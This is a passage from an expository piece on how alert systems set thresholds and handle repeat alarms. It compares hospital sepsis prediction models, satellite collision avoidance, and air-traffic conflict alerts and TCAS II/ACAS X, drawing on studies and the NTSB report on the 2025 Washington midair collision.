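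An operator that flies as announced may have to make an unnecessary burn, because Pc can fall below the threshold after the announcement, when cancelling would upset the plans of everyone who has relied on it. The announcement therefore commits the operator before the burn begins. NASA asks automated fleets that depend on the military's screening to allow up to 16 hours for it, so they may have to commit while most of the useful tracking is still to come. Faster screening would let them wait longer. SpaceX says its own system returns results within minutes.

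Neither Starlink case allowed sixteen hours' notice, since the danger arose less than five hours before one pass and the warning came half an hour before the other. Both cases are also difficult for Oktenli's rule that a machine should have less freedom when data are poor and communication has failed, because those were the conditions in which the satellites had to act fastest. Oktenli allows for this by letting the machine carry out the safest response that people have already approved for degraded data. Turning edge-on fits that description well, because it uses no fuel to change orbit, barely affects other operators' forecasts and ends when the satellite turns back. The October burn is harder to classify because it changed the orbit at short notice, near a satellite whose operator was sharing nothing. An operator who wants such a burn to be available has to approve it in advance and accept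 that the satellite will sometimes make one on a false alarm.

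## Hospital sepsis alerts: a risk score recalculated every 15 minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis looks much like other illnesses, so a doctor who immediately treats every patient who might have it will give many people antibiotics they do not need. Those drugs can cause allergic reactions, make dangerous gut infections more likely and help resistant bacteria spread.

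Hospital staff cannot work out the commitment point in advance, as satellite operators can. A patient with a borderline score may be an hour from organ failure or about to go home, and the score may cross the threshold several times before staff know which.

### From a score to an alert

The most widely used sepsis model in the United States comes from Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use for patient records. Version 2, released in 2022, combines vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and other data into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis.

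Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Because the score is not a probability, a hospital cannot set a threshold just by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. It has to run the model on its own patients to see how many cases each threshold catches and how many false alarms it produces.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. About 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. In each system, they looked for the score that would catch 60% of cases before sepsis began. The table also gives the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

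| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

With these thresholds, a patient who scores 25 would be 11 points above the cutoff in Michigan and 12 points below it at Emory. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own records, and their patients differ, so a doctor who moves between them has to relearn which scores are borderline. Hospitals also should not choose a model on AUROC alone. In the table, MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a larger share of its alerts are false than of Oregon's, because sepsis is less than a third as common among its patients.

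Thresholds can differ within one hospital group too. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases flagged) against specificity (the share of other patients not flagged) was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department, so a score of 12 is above the first threshold but below the second.

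Choosing a threshold this way also sets how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, possibly without anyone noticing. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity about the same weight as one of specificity. Patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by about 33 to 1, so a missed case counts as roughly 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, so a missed case counts as only about nine times as bad. A hospital that disagrees with those ratios should choose a different threshold.

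Some patients develop sepsis before they have a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour, before a blood count was available, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. The positive predictive values may also be slightly too high, because the study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria), and an alert can prompt both orders. This effect is probably small, since Dutta and colleagues found a similar positive predictive value of 20% at the same sensitivity when scores were hidden from clinicians.

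### Counting patients or counting scores

The model's positive predictive value is 13% to 26% if each patient is counted once, but much lower if every score above the threshold is counted separately. Using the second method, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted results both by patient and by prediction for the same 31,951 hospital stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, there were about six false alerts for each true one by patient and about 24 by prediction.

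The gap arises partly because the count by patient uses information that staff do not have. For a patient who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. A nurse cannot identify those eight hours in advance, and the count leaves out any false alerts before them. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

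Counting by prediction can count the same patient's false alerts many times. Tuttle and colleagues checked each patient's recent scores every hour, so someone who stayed above 25 for ten hours without developing sepsis would add about ten false alerts. Tufts used the general version of the model, and its AUC of 0.62 there was far below the results for locally trained versions, which were 0.75 to 0.85 in the four systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains by producing higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. A hospital that has trained the model on its own patients can probably expect an AUC above 0.62.

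### What alert silencing saves and what it hides

If a score stayed above the threshold for eight hours, an unrestricted system could issue 32 alerts about the same patient, one for each recalculation. The usual remedy is alert silencing, which blocks repeat alerts for a set time after the first. An 8-hour silence would reduce the 32 alerts to one. Wong and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. They recommend that hospitals use silencing.

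Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight hours of silence after an alert and found that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier in their stay. The silence that follows can then block a later alert that would have been correct.

The timing at Tufts makes this likely. In the first two hours after arrival, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An alert in those two hours would silence the system until eight to ten hours into the stay, which covers much of the 12-hour period in which 72% of sepsis cases began.

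Eight hours is also long compared with the warning the model gives. In three of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median time between the first alert and sepsis was under eight hours, and at Emory it was under two. Most of those patients would develop sepsis while further alerts were silenced, so if a nurse checked the patient after the first alert, found nothing and moved on, no second alert would come as the patient got worse.

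The simulation may exaggerate the harm. The Tufts scores were hidden from clinicians, so no one could examine a patient in response to the first alert and decide that it was safe to silence the rest. Staff may also already know that a patient is at risk, even if the remaining alerts have a low AUC. If the first alert has led a doctor to start treatment, silencing the next 20 does no harm. The patients who could be harmed are those whom staff examined and wrongly cleared, or whose first alert everyone ignored. To measure that harm, a hospital would have to record what staff did after each alert, which is impossible in a study of hidden scores.

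### One patient under three alert rules

The table compares the rules using an invented patient whose sepsis begins at 18:00. The threshold is 25. The table gives one score an hour instead of four to keep it short. The last column uses hysteresis, so the alert starts at 25 and ends only when the score falls below 20.

| Time | Score | Alert at every upward crossing | 8-hour silencing | Hysteresis |
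|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 22 | – | – | – |
| 09:00 | 26 | Alert | Alert | Alert starts |
| 10:00 | 24 | – | Silenced | Stays on |
| 11:00 | 27 | Alert | Silenced | Stays on |
| 12:00 | 23 | – | Silenced | Stays on |
| 13:00 | 26 | Alert | Silenced | Stays on |
| 14:00 | 24 | – | Silenced | Stays on |
| 15:00 | 41 | Alert | Silenced | Stays on |
| 16:00 | 58 | – | Silenced | Stays on |
| 17:00 | 60 | – | Alert | Stays on |

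If every crossing triggers an alert, staff receive four. The first three come from a score that moves between 23 and 27, which may be ordinary variation. The fourth, at 15:00, reflects a real change, but it looks the same as the others and reaches a nurse who has already dismissed three.

Silencing reduces the number of alerts to two. The second arrives at 17:00, two hours after the score jumped and one hour before the sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues use an eight-hour window, so the 09:00 alert counts as false because it came nine hours before the sepsis. The silencing it triggered also blocked three later alerts that would have counted as true.

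With hysteresis, the system issues a single alert and does not issue another when the score jumps to 41. That is acceptable if the alert is a coloured flag beside the patient's name, which staff see each time they look at the list, but it works badly if the alert is a pop-up that disappears once someone dismisses it.

All the rules in the table share the weakness of depending only on which side of the threshold the score is on. A hospital could instead silence repeat alerts while the score stays close to the level staff have already checked, and alert again if it rises by, say, 15 points. This patient would then trigger alerts at 09:00, 15:00 and 16:00, because the score rises by 15 points and then by another 17. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues tested such a rule, and it would add some false alarms, so a hospital should try it on past records first.

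### What nurses and doctors do with the alerts

Staff often ignore sepsis alerts. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI.

By contrast, nurses in two San Diego emergency departments answered most alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that only about 5.9% of alerts went unanswered. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately". These proportions stayed steady over five months.

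COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, which may explain part of the difference. But the San Diego team had also spent about six months preparing, with staff surveys, teaching sessions and a trial period in which doctors reviewed the model's output before nurses saw it. The comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

A click to dismiss an alert is also weak evidence that anyone has thought about the patient. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. One described pressing the "no suspected sepsis" button countless times just to clear the screen and get on with another task. A nurse complained of alerts set off by a fast heartbeat in a patient who had just got out of bed for the first time in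 two weeks. Clinicians also disliked alerts without a clear next step, and alerts from borderline scores are especially likely to lack one.

Staff may also dismiss an alert because they already suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the model's apparent accuracy therefore comes from patients whom clinicians were already investigating. But in the four-system study, the median true alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order that suggested a clinician had recognised sepsis.

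How long COMPOSER pauses its alerts about a patient depends on the nurse's answer. If the nurse selects "no infection suspected", the system sends no alerts about that patient for eight hours. If the nurse says that treatment is under way or that a doctor will be told, the pause lasts 12 hours. It is sensible to use the shorter pause for patients whom a nurse might have wrongly cleared. Eight hours may still be too long for them, because in tests on emergency patients COMPOSER's alerts came a median of only about two hours before doctors ordered antibiotics.

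### Whether patients do better

The best-known early evidence came from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University and cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration in May 2026. It monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 whose sepsis it had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to Boussina and colleagues' summary, mortality, organ failure and length of stay were lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert. The study was not randomised, and it compared patients whose alerts received different responses. Clinicians may confirm an alert more readily when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival regardless of the alert.

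After the San Diego hospitals introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of their sepsis patients died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives in five months. But the rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the five months fell mostly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not examine outcomes for patients who received antibiotics without having sepsis.

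Most of the evidence on sepsis alerts comes from non-randomised studies. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, covered 22 studies, only one of which was randomised. It pooled 18 of them and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. However, hospitals that install an alert usually also train staff and monitor sepsis care more closely, which may help even without the alert. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial that randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego to receive either the usual feedback on their sepsis care or rapid feedback from a language model. Those who received the rapid feedback followed the treatment standard more often, with no new bedside alert, but 30-day mortality did not differ significantly between the groups.

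The strongest evidence that alerts save lives comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2025. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* gives the main results. The trial covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. The wards switched the alert on at randomly assigned times. After an alert, patients on the screening wards were 30% more likely to have a lactate test and more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered. Their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower.

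The SCREEN alert used a short clinical checklist, not machine learning, so even a fairly crude alert can help if staff respond to it. This suggests that hospitals should put as much effort into the response as into the score. Because the trial only compared an alert with no alert, it cannot show where the threshold should be or what to do with patients just below it.

Smaller randomised studies mostly show faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from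 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, so outcomes were unlikely to improve much.

Results for children are less certain. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert that prompted a short team meeting about the patient. Children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

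### How COMPOSER treats unfamiliar and borderline patients

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that does not give every patient a score. Before calculating a risk score, the software compares the patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the data do not resemble the stored examples closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis prediction. Most sepsis models give a score even when the data are sparse or unlike anything in their training.

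In tests on more than six million predictions, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. It produced roughly 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. For about 1% of sepsis patients in a typical test group, it withheld every prediction during the period when a warning was needed.

The researchers acknowledge that it is not obvious what staff should do with a patient labeled indeterminate. If nothing appears on the screen, staff can't distinguish that patient from one with a low score. The researchers suggest sorting these cases by the reason for the label. For example, the system could recommend more blood tests for a patient with too many missing measurements.

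The "indeterminate" label deals with unfamiliar patients, but a familiar patient can also have a score close to the threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the system, COMPOSER-LLM, that handles those cases separately. It still issues alerts automatically for scores above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. A separate calculation then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the system issues an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

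The system uses a deferral band, sending borderline cases to a second automated check instead of a person. On past records, this raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The earlier version had a single threshold of 0.6. The new one can drop weak alerts above that level and add well-supported ones below it, which probably explains how it removed so many false alarms while missing few more cases. Results were similar on new patients in 2024.

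The 52.9% comes from a test in which about 17% of patients had sepsis, five times the share in the Tufts and four-system studies, so it is not comparable with the figures for Epic's model. The improvement over the older COMPOSER is more informative because both versions scored the same patients. Two of the researchers also read the records of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert came. Many of those patients would have needed a doctor's attention anyway, so the alerts were less wasteful than the term "false alarm" suggests.

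### Responses that staff can reverse

A nurse or doctor can respond to a borderline score without deciding whether the patient has sepsis. The easiest step is to examine the patient, repeating the vital signs and checking for a source of infection. This takes a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to treatment. It also adds information the score may lack, such as a recent walk that raised the patient's heart rate.

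A lactate test costs a little more. High lactate can mean that tissues are not getting enough oxygen. Under the rule for diagnostic tests in the first section, the test is worth ordering only if the result could change the decision whether to treat, as it often could for a borderline patient. If a patient is clearly in shock, treatment should not wait for the result.

Antibiotic treatment is only partly reversible. A doctor can stop the drugs after a day or two if the tests point to something else, but cannot undo an allergic reaction or a gut infection they have caused. A blood culture taken after treatment starts may also fail to grow the bacteria responsible, so staff should draw the culture first whenever that causes no serious delay, as the San Diego treatment standard requires. Without that culture, a doctor may have no good grounds for stopping the drugs later. Giving large amounts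 of intravenous fluid is also hard to reverse, especially in a patient with heart failure.

How long staff can spend on these checks depends on how likely sepsis is and how ill the patient already is. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 international guidelines separate "probable" from "possible" sepsis, and allow up to three hours of rapid investigation before antibiotics when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a 2025 study, used COMPOSER to sort patients into these two groups, with a score of 6 out of 11 as the dividing line. It used a separate model to estimate the risk of shock. The shock estimate is important for a patient who scores close to 6, because shock would rule out waiting in either group.

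To estimate roughly how much harm a delay does, suppose that 20% of alerts are right, that 10% of sepsis patients die, and that an hour's delay raises their risk of death by a relative 4%, to 10.4%. If staff spent an hour reassessing every patient before giving antibiotics, there would be one extra death for every 1,250 alerts. If they gave antibiotics to all 1,250 patients immediately, 1,000 people without sepsis would receive them, though some would have another infection that needed treatment. Even if reassessment perfectly identified who needed antibiotics, it would save lives overall only if needless antibiotics killed more than one in 1,000 recipients.

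If the reassessment took 15 minutes, extra deaths from the delay would fall to one in 5,000 alerts, and the wait would be worthwhile if needless antibiotics killed more than one in 4,000 of the patients given them. The 4% is an average from observational studies, and each hour of delay probably harms patients in shock much more. For a stable patient near the threshold, the figures support an immediate bedside check but give little support for waiting until the next alert, which 8-hour silencing could delay for most of a shift.

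## Mid-air collision alerts in the control tower and the cockpit

Air traffic controllers and pilots both receive collision alerts, but they respond under different rules. A conflict alert in a control tower warns that two aircraft may be getting too close, and the controller decides what to do. The most serious cockpit alert, a resolution advisory, is an instruction to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. Airline pilots have to follow it at once, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. Both kinds of alert usually come less than a minute before a possible collision, which leaves no time for the checks a nurse can make on a patient with a borderline sepsis score.

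On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter on an evaluation flight for its pilot hit American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. Equipment in the control tower and in the jet's cockpit had detected the danger before the collision.

### Twenty-six seconds in the tower

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, reconstructed the flight in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The helicopter was flying south along the river on a low-level route that passed under the approach to runway 33, which few arriving jets used. Controllers at the airport normally had to keep a helicopter and a jet at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. They could drop that minimum if a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft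 and agreed to stay clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and circling to land on runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and from the helicopter each was only a point of light. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, in which NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's full analysis, concludes that the instructor probably identified the wrong airplane.

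The table shows what happened after the tower's conflict alert began.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | The jet's collision avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the instruction |
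| 15 | The instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and again requests visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
| 6 | The instructor asks the helicopter's pilot to move left |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up sharply |
| 0 | The conflict alert restarts and the aircraft collide |

The aircraft were about 1.6 miles apart when the alert began, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. They were about 1 nautical mile (1.2 miles) apart by the time the controller spoke to the helicopter crew.

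The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert sounded, and responded to it after about six seconds. That was fairly quick. Homendy cites a study in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average, to detect different kinds of abnormal event. The weakness lay in what the controller then said: "PAT two five do you have the C-R-J in sight?" (PAT25 was the helicopter's call sign and the CRJ was the jet.)

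The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, requires controllers to issue a safety alert when they recognise that two aircraft are dangerously close. The controller says "traffic alert", gives the call sign and the other aircraft's position and, if possible, advises a turn, climb or descent, ending with "immediately". The NTSB found that if the controller had given either the helicopter crew or the other crew a safety alert with such an instruction, that crew could have acted in time to avoid the collision.

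The controller's question could not settle whether the helicopter was safe. The crew had already said they could see the jet, and they would have given the same answer if they were watching the wrong lights. Their answer therefore gave the controller little reason to change the decision, like a medical test that cannot move a patient across the treatment threshold. The exchange also used five of the remaining 20 seconds. Asking where the crew saw the jet would have been more informative, but with so little time left, an instruction to turn was better than any question.

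The controller's workload helps explain the choice. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that evening, and exchanged 29 radio transmissions with aircraft in the last two minutes. The NTSB says a short question took less mental effort than working out the clock position, distance and manoeuvre for a safety alert. The controller also expected visual separation to work because it had often worked before.

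The instruction to pass behind the jet was closer to what the situation required. But the controller could not have known that most of it had not reached the crew, and the instructor's reply sounded like agreement. The alert then stopped for seven seconds while the aircraft were still converging. A controller who relied on it could easily have taken the silence to mean the helicopter had turned away. Hysteresis would make such gaps less likely.

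### An alert that sounds the same for every conflict

The tower's software looks for conflicts in three ways. One method extends the aircraft's present paths in a straight line, another allows for manoeuvres, and the third measures how close the aircraft already are. Whichever method finds a conflict, the controller hears the same sound and sees the same letters, "CA", flashing beside both aircraft on the radar display. The controller has to work out how serious the conflict is and how long there is to act.

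Conflict alerts were common at the airport. Investigators could hear them in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions from the half hour before the crash. Radar recordings of the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers told the NTSB that they often received alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the problem.

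Visual separation made this worse. Once a helicopter pilot had accepted responsibility for avoiding a jet, the two aircraft could legally pass close enough to set off an alert. The software could calculate their positions and speeds, but it had no data on whether the pilot was looking at the right aircraft, which mattered most for a helicopter flying under the approach to runway 33. Better radar data would have prevented some false alarms, but it would not have shown which aircraft the pilot was looking at.

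Homendy also cites research from 2007 on 607 conflict alerts at 22 US air traffic facilities. At facilities that handle traffic near airports, controllers took no action on 44% of the alerts. When they did act, they had usually done so before the alert began. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which would leave a positive predictive value of 13% to 19%. Some nuisance alerts correctly detected aircraft that were close together, but didn't help because the controller had already acted. The researchers warned that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers and lead to poor responses to critical alerts.

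Katherine Wilson, who led the NTSB's work on controllers' performance, summarised its findings at a public meeting in January 2026. She said that conflict alerts were common at the airport, that desensitisation was a concern, and that alerts looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The NTSB did not conclude that desensitisation caused the collision. The controller responded after six seconds, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, that the controller heard the alert and ignored it. Frequent false alarms may still have made asking a question seem like enough, but the timing of the response cannot show whether they did.

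The NTSB recommended that the FAA make these alerts more noticeable and meaningful, vary them with the severity of the conflict (A-26-20), and train controllers to use them (A-26-21). An FAA manager told investigators that the software could already use different colours or sounds for the three detection methods. That would be a fairly small improvement, because a controller needs to know the time left and the likely miss distance more than which method raised the alarm. A later section describes laboratory experiments on how people respond to graded warnings.

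A more severe alert could also come with a firmer rule. For example, the FAA could require controllers to issue a safety alert whenever the system predicts a collision within 30 seconds and the aircraft have almost no vertical separation. Requiring one for every conflict alert would not be sensible, because at the rate recorded before the crash, the controller would have had to order an urgent manoeuvre about 17 times an hour, in busy airspace where one aircraft's turn can bring it towards another.

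In an earlier, similar request, the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign conflict alerts so that they reliably caught controllers' attention, and to reduce false alarms, according to AVweb's *Changes Needed In Systems And Training*. The FAA said it had fully addressed seven of the 2026 recommendations and planned to complete more than half by the end of 2027. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported the FAA's replies in May 2026 and found many of them vague, with promises to "review" or "evaluate" a recommendation. The FAA said it would provide updates on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027.

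The ALERT Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would set up a task force to plan improvements to the conflict alert system. In its analysis, the NTSB objected that the bill would require the FAA to submit a plan to Congress but not to make the improvements.

The FAA acted faster on visual separation, suspending its use between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace. FAA head Bryan Bedford told lawmakers that the agency had also developed new helicopter routes, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2026). These changes may reduce false alarms more than new software would, because controllers will less often let aircraft pass close enough to set off an alert.

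### How TCAS II measures the time left

The jet carried TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of controllers. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate direction. The United States decided to require such systems on large airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. According to NTSB (2026), TCAS II has been required on certain commercial aircraft since 1993.

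TCAS II bases its alerts mainly on the time to closest approach, which it estimates by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. A fixed distance threshold would give fast aircraft too little warning. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are almost 9 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet. At 200 knots, the closing speed of the aircraft near Washington, 35 seconds corresponds to less than 2 nautical miles.

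Time alone can also be misleading. If two aircraft on nearly parallel paths are 0.3 nautical miles apart and closing at only 10 knots, the formula gives 108 seconds, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore uses minimum distances as well. It also checks altitude, because aircraft that will cross well above or below each other do not need to manoeuvre.

The first alert is a traffic advisory, which comes about 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. A voice says "Traffic, traffic", the symbol for the other aircraft changes shape and colour, and the pilots look for it. They should not normally manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, because it does not indicate a safe direction.

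If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory usually follows about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. It calls for a vertical manoeuvre, with an instruction such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", because TCAS II cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough to recommend a turn. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that, for instance, one pilot climbs and the other descends. The system cannot issue a resolution advisory about an aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude, and it cannot detect an aircraft with no working transponder.

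The traffic advisory near Washington came when the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots. At that speed they would cover the distance in 19 seconds, which matches the time recorded on the flight. The NTSB says that at this low altitude TCAS II issues a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the closest approach, or at 0.3 nautical miles if that comes first. The system gave the advisory when it should have, but its design did not allow a resolution advisory so close to the ground.

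### Advice that changes during a manoeuvre

TCAS II recalculates the encounter about once a second. To choose the first resolution advisory, it compares the likely results of climbing and descending, assuming the pilot starts to respond within about five seconds. It selects the direction that should give more vertical separation, then normally the gentlest manoeuvre that will give enough.

Later data can change the advice. If the pilot is climbing but the gap is growing too slowly, the system can strengthen the advisory to "Increase climb", which raises the target climb rate from about 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute. Once the aircraft have enough vertical separation, it can weaken the advisory to "Level off", which keeps the pilot from climbing further into other aircraft's airspace. If the other aircraft is also climbing, the system may have to reverse the advice and tell the pilot to descend.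 After the aircraft have passed, a voice announces "Clear of conflict".

A reversal can prevent a collision, but it takes several seconds. The pilot first has to stop the climb and may lose height already gained before the new direction gives any benefit. If the system changed direction every time the estimated separation slightly favoured the other side, measurement errors could make the pilot alternate between climbing and descending and make little progress either way. The system should therefore reverse an advisory that the pilot is already following only when there is a good reason.

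### ACAS X and the price of changing advice

Engineers wrote TCAS II as a long set of rules for different situations. Its intended successor, ACAS X, instead uses a table that a computer prepares before flight. Each entry covers a combination of circumstances, including the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the aircraft and the advisory already in effect. The entry lists an expected penalty for each possible advisory and for issuing none. In flight, the equipment estimates the current situation, looks up the penalties and selects the option with the lowest, subject to coordination with the other aircraft.

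The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision or near-collision and much smaller penalties to interrupting the pilot, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. The computer starts with the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft are too close, and works backwards a second at a time. For each situation and each piece of advice, it adds the immediate penalty to the average penalty of the situations that may come next, assuming the best advice follows. The result accounts for the chance that the pilot reacts late or the other aircraft changes course.

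An invented example shows how the table is used to determine whether the system should wait. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000, an advisory carries a penalty of 100, and an immediate advisory would leave a 0.1% chance of a collision. The expected penalty for acting now is 100 plus 10, or 110. If the system waits for one more update, there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft turns away and no advisory is necessary. In the other 30% of cases, a later advisory would leave a 0.5% chance of a collision, for an expected penalty of 100 plus 50, or 150. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 30% of 150, or 45, which is lower than 110, so the system does not issue an advisory yet.

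A few seconds later, the same uncertainty about the other aircraft can justify immediate action. If delay would now leave a 5% chance of a collision in the 30% of cases where the advisory is needed, the expected loss in those cases is 600. Across all cases, the average loss from waiting rises to 180, so the system issues the advisory. It repeats this value-of-waiting calculation from the first section every second until the aircraft have passed.

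The cost of changing advice works in a similar way. Suppose a climb already in progress leaves a 1.2% chance of a collision, while reversing to a descent would leave 0.5%. The expected collision costs are 120 and 50. If a reversal adds a cost of 100, the descent's total is 150, so the system continues to advise the climb. If new data raise the danger from climbing to 3%, its cost becomes 300 and the system reverses the advice. With these numbers, a reversal has to reduce the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point.

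The table therefore has a form of hysteresis built in. The penalties the designers chose and their model of how pilots and aircraft behave determine how readily the advisory changes. A pilot who receives an advisory cannot see those assumptions and has no time to question them.

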